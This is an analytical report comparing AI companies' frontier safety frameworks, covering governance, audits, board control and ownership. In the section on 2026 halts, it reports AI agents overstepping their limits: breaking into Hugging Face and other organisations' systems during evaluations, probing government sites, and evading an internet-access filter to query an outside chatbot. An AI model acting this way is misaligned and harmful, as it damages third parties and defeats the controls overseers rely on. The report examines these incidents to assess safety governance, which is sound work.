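In an October 2025 report, G42 still wrote that it "will conduct annual external governance audits". The report doesn't name an auditor or contain any findings. It promises further details of the audit processes, but the most specific one it gives is that G42 conducts "conformity assessments" as needed. External auditing is also one of the 23 initiatives under G42's Responsible AI Policy. G42 says that many of these are under way and the rest are scheduled, but doesn't say which group includes auditing. The first review wasn't due yet, so G42 may still have met the deadline.

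G42 also plans to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Outside bodies can certify a company against this standard, and certification would provide an outside check on whether G42 has working procedures. But a company can align with the standard without seeking certification, and certification wouldn't show that a particular model was safe.

G42 has promised to have the reviews, but it does not say in either of its descriptions that it will publish the findings. A short public summary of the first audit could answer several questions that G42's other documents leave open, such as whether any business leader has received an exception for a frontier model.

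Cohere aligns its security programme with SOC 2 Type II, an audit in which an outside accountant checks over several months whether a company's security controls work. Such an audit could cover a fair amount of what Cohere promises on security, such as its strict limits on which staff can access unreleased model weights. It doesn't cover the release decision, so an accountant could confirm that the access controls worked without learning who approved Command A+ or what the final evaluation found.

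Neither Cohere nor Naver provides for an outside audit of the framework as a whole, and METR doesn't quote such a provision from Magic. The four aren't unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight "largely absent" across the twelve frameworks they scored, and they gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. Without internal auditors who follow the framework, an outside auditor would have little to start from except records kept by the teams under review.

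### Could a demanding customer do the job?

Outside customers have one kind of veto over Cohere's models, since they can refuse to use them. Under Cohere's framework, customers may run their own tests before launching a product built on its models. Cohere will help them meet any "additional thresholds" and does extra testing with them at their request. A bank that disliked the results could cancel its launch, but Cohere could keep selling the same model to everyone else.

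G42's review committees can block the purchase of an AI system from a supplier, but G42 gives no outsider the same power over its own releases. When a G42 team wants to buy a system, the supplier has to answer a checklist of more than forty questions about matters such as training data, bias tests and legal compliance. The team doesn't buy the system if the committees think the risks are too high or don't have enough information to judge them. This is a good rule because a supplier can't get approval by withholding information.

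There is a good case for relying on customers. Cohere sells to banks, manufacturers and public bodies, and says they "expect and require" high standards of safety and security. These customers are independent of Cohere, often have their own security staff and can switch suppliers. They also buy again each year, so a supplier that misled them once would lose business later. A small AI company may well fear losing its largest customer more than it fears a critical report from a non-profit.

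This pressure works on harms that fall on the customer, most clearly a leak of the customer's data. It also works on insecure code, which the customer has to run, and on discrimination in hiring, since Cohere notes that its customers may have legal duties not to discriminate. For these risks, a business customer may be a better check than a government tester because it knows exactly how it will use the model.

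It works badly for harms that fall on strangers. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping somebody cause $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a $1 million test that could remove the risk would be well worth its cost. But if the supplier has 1,000 similar customers, who together would suffer 1% of the damage, each of them has an expected loss of only $50 a year. None of them would pay for the test, and none would be foolish to refuse. (All of these figures are invented, but the gap would remain large under most reasonable assumptions.)

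Customers may even push for fewer refusals. Cohere says that their priorities inform its goal of minimising over-refusal. A customer hears from its employees when a model refuses to discuss a legitimate chemical, but it probably never finds out that the model would have helped a terrorist. If the modelling staff hear only these complaints, they could easily make the model a little too willing to answer dangerous requests.

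A customer's veto also comes after training, when somebody could already have stolen the model, and it has no effect on people who download published weights.

Governments are a partial exception, because they are customers that also have reason to care about harm to third parties. A ministry could make a test for biological risks a condition of its contract, and if Cohere changed the model to pass, other customers would benefit too. This seems promising for a company that sells to the public sector, but the ministry would have to think of asking for the test, since Cohere's framework doesn't require it.

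The defence fits Naver less well. Its consumer services have tens of millions of users, who can report problems through its feedback channels but can't realistically test a model before using it. If the assistant in the hypothetical case could help with a weapon, ordinary users would be very unlikely to find out, and the few who did might be people who would misuse it.

### The four companies compared

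The table uses version 2.0 of Naver's framework. For Magic and G42, "not stated" means we did not find the information in the passages that METR and others quote, or in G42's own summary and Transparency Report.

| | Magic | Cohere | Naver | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to halt training | Not stated; the policy says "we" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated in the framework; since October 2025, a Review Committee can halt projects in extreme cases |
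| Who decides on release | Not stated | The Chief Scientist, by delegation from the chief executive; who now has this authority is unclear | The board or its risk management committee has the final say on AI safety; who approves an ordinary launch is not stated | Not stated in the framework; since October 2025, apparently the frontier committee and the Responsible AI team |
| Trigger for training | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench before dangerous-capability tests are ready halts development; passing a red line may lead to a pause | None stated | None stated | Failure to reach the required security level pauses the model's further development |
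| Trigger for release | Alarming test results make safeguards a condition of "wide use" | A significant regression from earlier versions | A high-impact service needs an assessment first; no result that must delay launch is stated | Failure to reach the required protection against misuse restricts deployment |
| Role of the board of directors | Receives coding scores and approves changes to the threshold; no stated duty to act | Not stated | Final decision-maker; which matters must reach it is not stated | Receives reports on roles and incentives; no stated part in decisions about models |
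| Outside review | Experts' input on dangerous-capability tests and threshold changes; possible help with coding tests | Penetration tests before major releases; optional outside red-teaming; customers' own tests | Advice from independent experts on evaluations and important decisions; when and from whom is not stated | Annual external reviews of compliance, with none reported by October 2025; red-teaming by third parties |
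| Effect of a bad outside result | Advice only | Cohere should fix security flaws before launch; a customer can refuse the model only for itself | Advice only | Not stated |

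## Are these provisions vaguer than those of the largest developers?

Magic, Cohere and Naver are vaguer than Anthropic and OpenAI about who decides and what would make them act. G42 is about as specific as OpenAI. The answer also depends on which large developer is used for comparison, because Google DeepMind no longer names the bodies that oversee its safety decisions.

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, scoring twelve frameworks in a study first posted in December 2025 and since revised. On each criterion, a company got 0% for not mentioning a practice and 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We will" earned more than "we may consider", so the scores partly measure vagueness.

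Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and G42 third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%. The median was 18%. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) took the last three places.

Even the best of these scores is low, because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their rules. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% overall if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. For governance, which covers who decides, who objects and who checks, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

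That gap is the largest in the study, and it weakens the excuse that companies are vague because they are waiting for the science. The excuse is fair for measuring the risk from a new model, which nobody yet knows how to quantify. But a company can decide who signs a release without any new research, and banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors.

### Where the four companies gain and lose points

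The table gives the governance scores that bear most directly on halting training or release.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | G42 | Naver | Magic | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 50% | 34% | 13% | 60% | 13% | 19% | 5% |
| Advice and challenge | 35% | 48% | 14% | 25% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External audit | 75% | 75% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
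| Oversight by the board or another body | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0% | 45% | 5% | 0% |

These figures are from the study's appendix, which differs slightly from its main text. In the main text, Stelling and colleagues give G42 only 25% for internal audit, Google DeepMind 10% for internal audit, and OpenAI 50% for external audit. G42's overall governance score is 38% in the main text and 42% in the appendix, and OpenAI's is 35% in the main text and 39% in the appendix. The seven companies rank in the same order in both: Anthropic, G42, OpenAI, Naver, Google DeepMind, Magic, Cohere.

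Some of the high scores are less impressive given the provisions that earned them. G42 leads on decision-making largely because it got 90% for having a management-level risk committee, the Frontier AI Governance Board, which has no stated power to stop anything. Naver and OpenAI both got 90% for oversight by the board of directors. (The 45% in the table averages this with their 0% for oversight by a body outside the board.) Naver earned its score by giving the board or its risk management committee the final decision. OpenAI's board committee can also demand reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI's provision seems clearly better, because Naver's directors can decide only what somebody brings to them.

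Cohere's 25% score for having a risk officer is odder, because a risk officer is meant to challenge whoever makes the decisions, and at Cohere the Chief Scientist makes them. Anthropic's 75% score on the same criterion has a milder version of this problem, since its Responsible Scaling Officer both oversees the policy and approves decisions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether this officer decides or advises.

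The most relevant criterion is whether a company commits to stopping development when it can't achieve the necessary safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%. The other eight companies, including all four covered here, scored 25% or less. This seems harsh on G42, whose wording is stronger than xAI's. G42 wrote that further development "must be paused" if security is inadequate, while xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. The low score seems right for Cohere and Naver, because neither has a rule for stopping training.

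### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Under this method, a careful company that publishes little will look worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. They also checked whether a process existed, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for an audit by an incompetent auditor.

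G42's third place in particular may call for caution. Companies outside the five leading developers have the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Perhaps the leaders could learn from them, but a company far from building a dangerous model also risks little by promising to pause one. G42 scored 90% for promising yearly external reviews, regardless of whether any took place.

Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, and they disclose that SaferAI helped G42 with its framework. Three of them also co-wrote the proposal that the study's criteria come from. G42 may therefore have scored well partly because its advisers and its examiners had the same idea of what a good framework contains. They quote the passages behind their scores, so readers can check whether those passages justify G42's scores.

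A more practical limit is that two of the scored documents are out of date. Naver scored 90% for a quarterly evaluation schedule that it has since dropped. Anthropic ranked first with version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind?

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote one report on what a model could do and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both reports and made "the ultimate determination". Before deployment, Anthropic then had to share the decision and the reports with its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

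The directors would have seen the results of dangerous-capability tests before a launch, though the model didn't need their approval. By contrast, Magic promises to show its directors only coding scores, and Cohere doesn't promise to show its directors anything. Anthropic's staff could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to one or more directors if the complaint was about that officer. G42 doesn't specify where complaints about its own reviewers would go.

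Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had the highest score for its commitments, but it withdrew one of the most important of them within three months of the study's first appearance. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation with changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made without giving clear reasons.

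OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and remaining risks, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, may accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

This decision process is the most complete in the seven frameworks because it has an adviser, a decider and someone above the decider. But executives who want to release models still make the first decision. The board's power also matters only if the directors use it, which they are more likely to do after a launch than in the two weeks before one.

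OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework adds a firm rule that OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. But it doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for more detail. It also describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment", which gives the people making it a lot of discretion.

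Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific. Version 2.0 listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council, joined by "and/or", so a reader couldn't tell which council handled what. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 replaced all three names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Cohere's framework is now more specific than Google DeepMind's about who approves a release, even though nobody outside Cohere can be sure who has the Chief Scientist's authority.

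The largest developers' provisions aren't uniformly clearer. Naver and Google DeepMind have both removed specific provisions when revising their frameworks, and executives made the final decision at both Cohere and Anthropic (under version 2.2 of its framework). Anthropic and OpenAI differ from the smaller companies mainly in that the decision-maker receives written reports, an identified group may object, and the directors have a stated role.

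### Measuring yourself against your competitors

Several of the leading companies make their standards depend on what others do. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards if a competitor had developed an equally dangerous model without them, though it would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.

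The argument for these clauses is that restraint achieves little if everyone can get the same help elsewhere, and a company that holds back alone may lose its influence to a less careful one. The objection is that each company can use earlier lapses by others to justify its own. If company A releases a model with weak safeguards, company B's equally weak model adds hardly any risk, and company C can then cite both to justify releasing another.

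The effect is stronger for a company behind the leaders. Almost nothing it builds will be unique, so a purely relative standard might never restrict it. G42's comparison rule avoids this problem because it counts only competitors' models that evaluators have found to be safe.

### The biological result at OpenAI

In the hypothetical biological-weapons case, the result would closely match one of OpenAI's published risk tiers, which describes a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The evaluator could therefore argue from the company's own definition, as at G42, without having to persuade anyone that the subject matters.

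The Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and recommend whether to launch. OpenAI's rule would require a delay if leadership thought the safeguards were insufficient. But leadership could launch on schedule if it thought a new filter was good enough, even if the group objected. The board could reverse that decision if it found out in time.

Something similar would probably happen at Magic or Naver, where somebody would also propose a filter and call it sufficient. Unlike them, OpenAI would have to document why the risk was acceptable, and it has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments. If the filter failed a month later, outsiders could compare the written justification with the facts.

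### What did the halts of 2026 depend on?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons. These are the best available cases for examining whether detailed rules lead developers to stop work.

Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

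On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, then suspended some of the model's training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a hold on its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

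The framework probably contributed to the first of these halts. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't prove otherwise. That rule would require pausing work that lacked the new controls. The training pause fits the rule too, but it followed an attack on another company, which would have been reason enough to pause.

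The next halt is harder to trace to a rule. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

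Either way, OpenAI paused because of something the agents had done rather than a score on a capability test. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, so it had no settled threshold that obliged it to pause. It seems to have decided that it couldn't safely continue, which was sensible, but a company with no framework could have made the same decision.

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk may have required this decision, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI both sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether the model meets it.

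Anthropic's pause was narrower. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its earlier pledge to pause can't have required this, because Anthropic had dropped that pledge six months before.

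As far as is publicly known, both companies presented these as company decisions. It's unclear whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended any of the halts, whether leadership needed persuading, or whether the board's committee intervened. It's also unclear what part Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer played. Outsiders therefore couldn't check who had used the decision rules, even at the two companies with the most detailed ones.

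These cases make it hard to claim that a company needs a detailed framework to stop. Meta is another example. It got only 15% for governance, yet Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The rules may still matter, because the public can see when a company stopped but not when it should have stopped but didn't. The main halts at OpenAI and Anthropic also came after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Testing for dangerous capabilities is meant to let a company stop before that happens, and by this measure the detailed frameworks did rather badly in July.

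OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret. A small company whose agent misbehaved inside its own systems might face no such pressure. Written rules matter more at such a company, because an employee who wants to stop a training run would have little else to appeal to.

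The four companies' frameworks would not clearly cover the September incident. At Magic, it might count as a warning sign for autonomous replication, which could lead to a pause "in the worst case". G42 has no threshold for autonomy, though its Review Committee can halt projects in extreme cases. Cohere has no rule for halting training, and Naver has dropped loss of control as a category. A short additional rule could require that if a model acts outside its permitted environment, the run stops until an identified person approves its restart. The companies could adopt this rule without first working out how to set thresholds. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in version 2.2, to develop procedures for incidents that included pausing training.

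### Does a small company need all this?

The four companies have a reasonable defence. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models and can afford specialists to examine them. A company whose models are clearly weaker than ones anybody can download adds little danger. If it copied OpenAI's committees, it would spend money and its best engineers' time reviewing models that couldn't hurt many people. On this view, Cohere's 8% reflects a sensible decision to save that money and time.

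METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a useful test of this defence because METR wrote it for exactly such companies. It is a template with blanks for the details, and it has two stages. The first applies immediately and relies on cheap tests. A company may treat its model as safe to develop and release, at least as regards catastrophes, if three things are true:

- The model scores below chosen limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR's example is to set the limits below the best models of early 2024.
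- It also scores below limits on tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The company sets these well below the scores of human experts and leading models.
- The company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these stops being true, the second stage begins, with thorough testing and possible halts.

The first stage needs very few people and has no advisory group, board committee or second signature. One role or team makes sure the tests happen, and a committee approves changes to the rules at least two weeks before they take effect. The company publishes its scores with each model and gives them to an outside auditor every three to six months, along with a forecast of when it will reach a limit. When a model reaches a limit, the responsible person tells the chief executive, the auditor and the whole organisation.

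METR accepts that smaller companies need fewer layers of oversight, but it keeps three requirements that take few resources: a responsible person, a numerical threshold set in advance and an outsider who is told the result. A company with fifty employees could meet all three. The four companies mostly don't, so their size explains less of their vagueness than has been argued.

Magic's policy is fairly close in design to METR's template, since it also relies on an easily run test before more demanding ones. In the template, however, LiveCodeBench is only an example of a test for the AI research danger, and there are separate tests for biology and hacking. Adding such tests would fill the largest gap in Magic's policy and would require a few more benchmarks. Magic's 50% limit may also be high. METR lists a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, and advises setting limits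 significantly below such reference scores. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's problems change over time. Magic also doesn't promise to share its scores with an auditor, as a company using the template would.

G42's preliminary tests follow the same logic as METR's first stage, and G42 would meet much of this lighter standard if it published the scores. Cohere and Naver have no such stage and set no score that would show their models are still behind, so anyone who defends them on that ground is relying on an impression.

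That impression can also go out of date. A new large model in 2026 could easily exceed limits based on early 2024, and a company might then want to compare itself with today's leaders instead. That would be a poor test of danger, because help with a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether the model ranks first in the world or twentieth. A company two years behind will reach the capabilities that worried the leaders two years ago, possibly with weaker safeguards, and in Cohere's case perhaps with weights that anyone can download. Other open models may offer the same help by then, but the company would have to test its model against them to know.

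Once a company passes a limit, METR's template becomes stricter than the leading developers' frameworks. A committee and an outside organisation decide together which dangerous capabilities the company can rule out, and both must approve the safety argument before the company trains a leading model further. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting its dangerous capability tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development. An outside body audits compliance every year.

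It is easy to be strict in a template when no product is waiting for release, and METR warns that the template's second stage may still be inadequate for the most advanced developers. A small company might also struggle to find an outsider qualified to approve its safety arguments, but it would need one only after its own scores showed it was no longer safely behind, and the regular forecasts would give it time to look.

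## Could a board or a safety officer overrule the people who control these companies?

The board of directors at any of the four companies could legally overrule the chief executive, but a safety officer probably couldn't. None of the four is known to require the board's consent before an executive dismisses the person responsible for safety. Whether the directors would use their power depends on who chooses them, what they are told, and how staff and investors would respond.

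The label "small founder-controlled lab" fits at most one of the four companies.

### Magic is small, and Cohere no longer is

Magic is a small company whose founders hold at least two of the top jobs. One of them, Eric Steinberger, is chief executive. No merger, listing or large new investment in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Magic hasn't disclosed how many votes the founders have, who sits on the board, or whether investors such as Sequoia and CapitalG can appoint directors, so outsiders can't tell whether the founders could outvote the investors.

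In April 2026, Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, in a deal that values the combined business at about $20 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Investors had valued Cohere alone at just under $7 billion in 2025. The two companies settled terms in September, Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. The merged company will have more than 1,000 staff and keep Cohere's name, but the deal still needed regulators' approval when ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI* described the plans.

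Cohere hasn't published what share of the votes Aidan Gomez, its co-founder and chief executive, holds, or said who will get board seats after the merger. The Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets, could become an influential shareholder. It is leading a funding round of about $600 million, a sum that would buy roughly 3% of a $20 billion company. Schwarz will also receive Cohere shares in exchange for its stake of more than 20% in Aleph Alpha, and its cloud business will host Cohere's systems.

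Schwarz's record at Aleph Alpha suggests that a minority investor can have more influence than the size of its stake implies. The Decoder reports that the group gained increasing say over strategy and personnel. In August 2025 a former head of Lidl's online business became co-chief executive alongside the founder, Jonas Andrulis, and by October Andrulis had to give up the post. The same could happen to Gomez, though he is negotiating from a stronger position because Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large language models.

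Governments may gain influence too. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026), a Russian-language report on the merger, mentions that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest another $3 billion. Cohere (2026) promises "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Digital sovereignty means customers' and countries' control over their own data and systems. Such safeguards would presumably stop a foreign owner from misusing the company, but they wouldn't necessarily give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

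### Naver's founder owns about 4%

Lee Hae-jin, who founded Naver and chairs its board, is its most important figure even without a large shareholding. He owned 4.03% before the American chipmaker Nvidia invested in the company, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia’s $1 billion investment fuels Naver’s AI factory pivot*. South Korea's national pension fund held 9.49% and the asset manager BlackRock 7.31%, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia to make $1 bil. investment in Naver next week* (2026). On 6 November 2026, Nvidia paid $1 billion for new shares that gave it a 4.13% stake, The Korea Times reported in *Nvidia finalizes payment of $1 bil., acquires over 4% stake in Naver* (2026).

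| Shareholder | Before Nvidia's investment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| National pension fund | 9.49% | about 9.1% |
| BlackRock | 7.31% | about 7.0% |
| Nvidia | not among the largest holders | 4.13% |
| Lee Hae-jin | 4.03% | about 3.9% |

The approximate figures assume that the other three neither bought nor sold shares. Korea JoongAng Daily had projected a slightly lower 3.84% for Lee, because it expected Nvidia to own about 4.5%.

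Lee has under 4% of the votes, so he couldn't win a contested shareholder vote alone. But he returned as chairman after about seven years and has since taken a much more prominent part in management, mainly because of AI (정, 2026, *AI가 깨운 '은둔의 경영자'···네이버 이해진, 경영 전면서 광폭 행보*). If an AI safety decision goes to the full board and not just to its risk management committee, anyone appealing against management would be appealing partly to a chairman who is personally leading the company's push into AI.

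Naver's leaders have little financial reason to welcome a delay. In the first half of 2026, the board gave both Lee and the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, bonuses that it justified partly by 2025 revenue of 12 trillion won and operating profit of 2.2 trillion won. At least 35% of Choi's pay comes as shares, and the number she receives depends on how Naver's share price performs against other large Korean companies. These details come from 정 (2026), *최수연 네이버 대표, 상반기 보수 26억원⋯이해진 의장 16억원*. The board also credited Lee with improving governance, but AI safety isn't among the reported reasons for either bonus.

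Shareholders have pushed in the same direction, complaining at the annual meeting in March 2026 that Naver had missed out on a rising stock market, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *“초강세장에서 네이버 소외” 주총서 불만 쏟아낸 주주들*. They also elected the chief financial officer to the board. Nvidia made its investment conditional on Naver first securing at least $9 billion of other funding for data centres, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver secures Nvidia’s $1b backing for AI factory push*, but no safety condition has been reported.

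The pension fund might be an exception. It invests across the Korean economy on behalf of much of the population, so a disaster caused by a Naver model would hurt its other holdings and its members. In principle, it should care more than a specialist technology investor does about harm to people outside the company. But the fund takes no part in Naver's launch decisions, and it would probably learn of a problem from the news.

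### G42 answers to Abu Dhabi, and partly to Washington

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* describes him as the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president. He also chairs the council responsible for AI policy in Abu Dhabi, so if G42's safety staff took a concern about the company to the local authorities, they might well be taking it to him.

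G42 is privately held and doesn't appear to have published how much of it each owner holds. Its investors include the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Mobile World Live noted that the companies didn't specify the size of the stake.

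The Emirati state news agency, WAM, named seven G42 directors in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* (2025), after a meeting that November. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026) lists five of them, including Tahnoon and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as attending an October 2026 board meeting of MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in OpenAI and Anthropic. The two who didn't attend, Smith and Silver Lake's Egon Durban, seem the most likely to disagree with the chairman, but they represent minority investors, and any veto they have would be in agreements that outsiders haven't seen.

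Martin Edelman, another of the directors, also had a place on the Frontier AI Governance Board because he was G42's general counsel. He could therefore raise a safety problem directly with the chairman and the outside directors, without waiting for the Executive Leadership Committee to pass it on. The framework doesn't give him this role, and the next general counsel might not have a seat on the board of directors.

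The US government may have more practical power over G42 than any of its minority shareholders. In July 2026 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the most advanced AI chips without a licence. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that this permission expires in April 2027 unless G42 becomes a US company or the department renews it. Nobody seems sure what becoming a US company would involve. G42 could incorporate in an American state, sell a majority stake, which it has held exploratory talks about, or put its most sensitive work under American control with a separate board.

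Tahnoon has adapted the company to American demands before. A CIA operative advised him on what G42 needed to do to earn Washington's trust, according to Outlook India's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation. But American officials were worried about G42's links with China, and they might not care whether a model gives novices too much help with biology. Microsoft says its partnership with G42 rests on a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, to follow best practice in developing AI responsibly. If that agreement covers dangerous models, Smith could appeal to it.

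### The right to decide and control over the decision

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) why a person with the right to decide may have little influence on the decision. They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A board that approves every proposal from a well-informed chief executive has formal authority but has mostly lost real authority.

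In their model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort learning about possible projects. If the superior learns enough, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, he recommends the one he prefers, and she accepts because their interests are similar enough that his choice is better for her than no project. If neither learns enough, no project goes ahead. If E is the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is, the subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e.

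Suppose that directors have a 10% chance of understanding a model's risks by themselves and management has a 90% chance (the numbers are invented). Although the directors always have the final say, they make the choice themselves in only 10% of cases. Management effectively makes it in 81%, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to proceed.

Aghion and Tirole include urgency and overloaded superiors among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. The hypothetical biological-weapons case would involve both. A director with another full-time job can't repeat the experiment two weeks before a launch, and will have to ask the people who built the model what the results mean. Magic's rule that engineers must tell the board about high coding scores helps a little, because it makes the directors more likely to know something independently.

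In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens by default when nobody is informed. Naver's 2024 framework had a similar default for its riskiest systems, but version 2.0 doesn't, so management may not even need to persuade the directors.

Closer supervision has a drawback, because a subordinate who is often overruled has less reason to investigate. This is an argument for Cohere's decision to give one scientist final authority over releases, since someone whose judgement counts will probably study an AI model more carefully than an adviser whom everybody ignores. The argument works only if the scientist cares about the right risks. The theoretical model behind it also assumes that the superior and the subordinate both bear the consequences of their choice, whereas most victims of a dangerous AI model would have no connection with the company.

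### Founders often lose control, but to investors

*Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, by Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko, examines the boards of several thousand venture-backed American startups. Founders typically control the board when the company is formed. After the second round of funding, they typically share control with investors, and an independent director holds the tie-breaking vote. In later rounds, control passes to the investors.

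Founders also often lose the top job. Noam Wasserman examined 212 American startups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing.

This evidence suggests that Steinberger and Gomez may not be able to outvote everyone else. Magic and Cohere have both raised money several times, and investors usually control the board of a company at Cohere's stage. But the figures are averages across many industries, and investors competing to fund a well-known AI company may accept worse terms. The founders Wasserman studied also started their companies in the late 1990s and early 2000s, before it became common for technology founders to hold shares with extra votes.

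Even if investors control the board, it may not favour a halt. Suppose a company worth $5 billion would gain $200 million by launching a model now instead of waiting three months, but the launch has a 1 in 200 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, more than the gain, so the company should wait.

Its shareholders can't lose more than the $5 billion their shares are worth, however, so their expected loss is only $25 million. For an investor with 20% of the company, launching has an expected gain of $40 million and an expected loss of $5 million. A director who represents that investor could understand the test results perfectly and still vote to launch.

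Venture funds have another reason to accept such a bet: they spread their money over many companies and rely on a few large successes to pay for the failures. The directors they appoint might still support a short delay to avoid a scandal just before a listing, and those directors have their own reputations to protect. An independent director with a deciding vote may be more open to a safety officer's argument, particularly if that director owns few shares. Neither Magic nor Cohere has said whether it has such a director.

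### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal authority to fire a popular chief executive. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could not elect the nonprofit's directors, whose duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI to benefit humanity.

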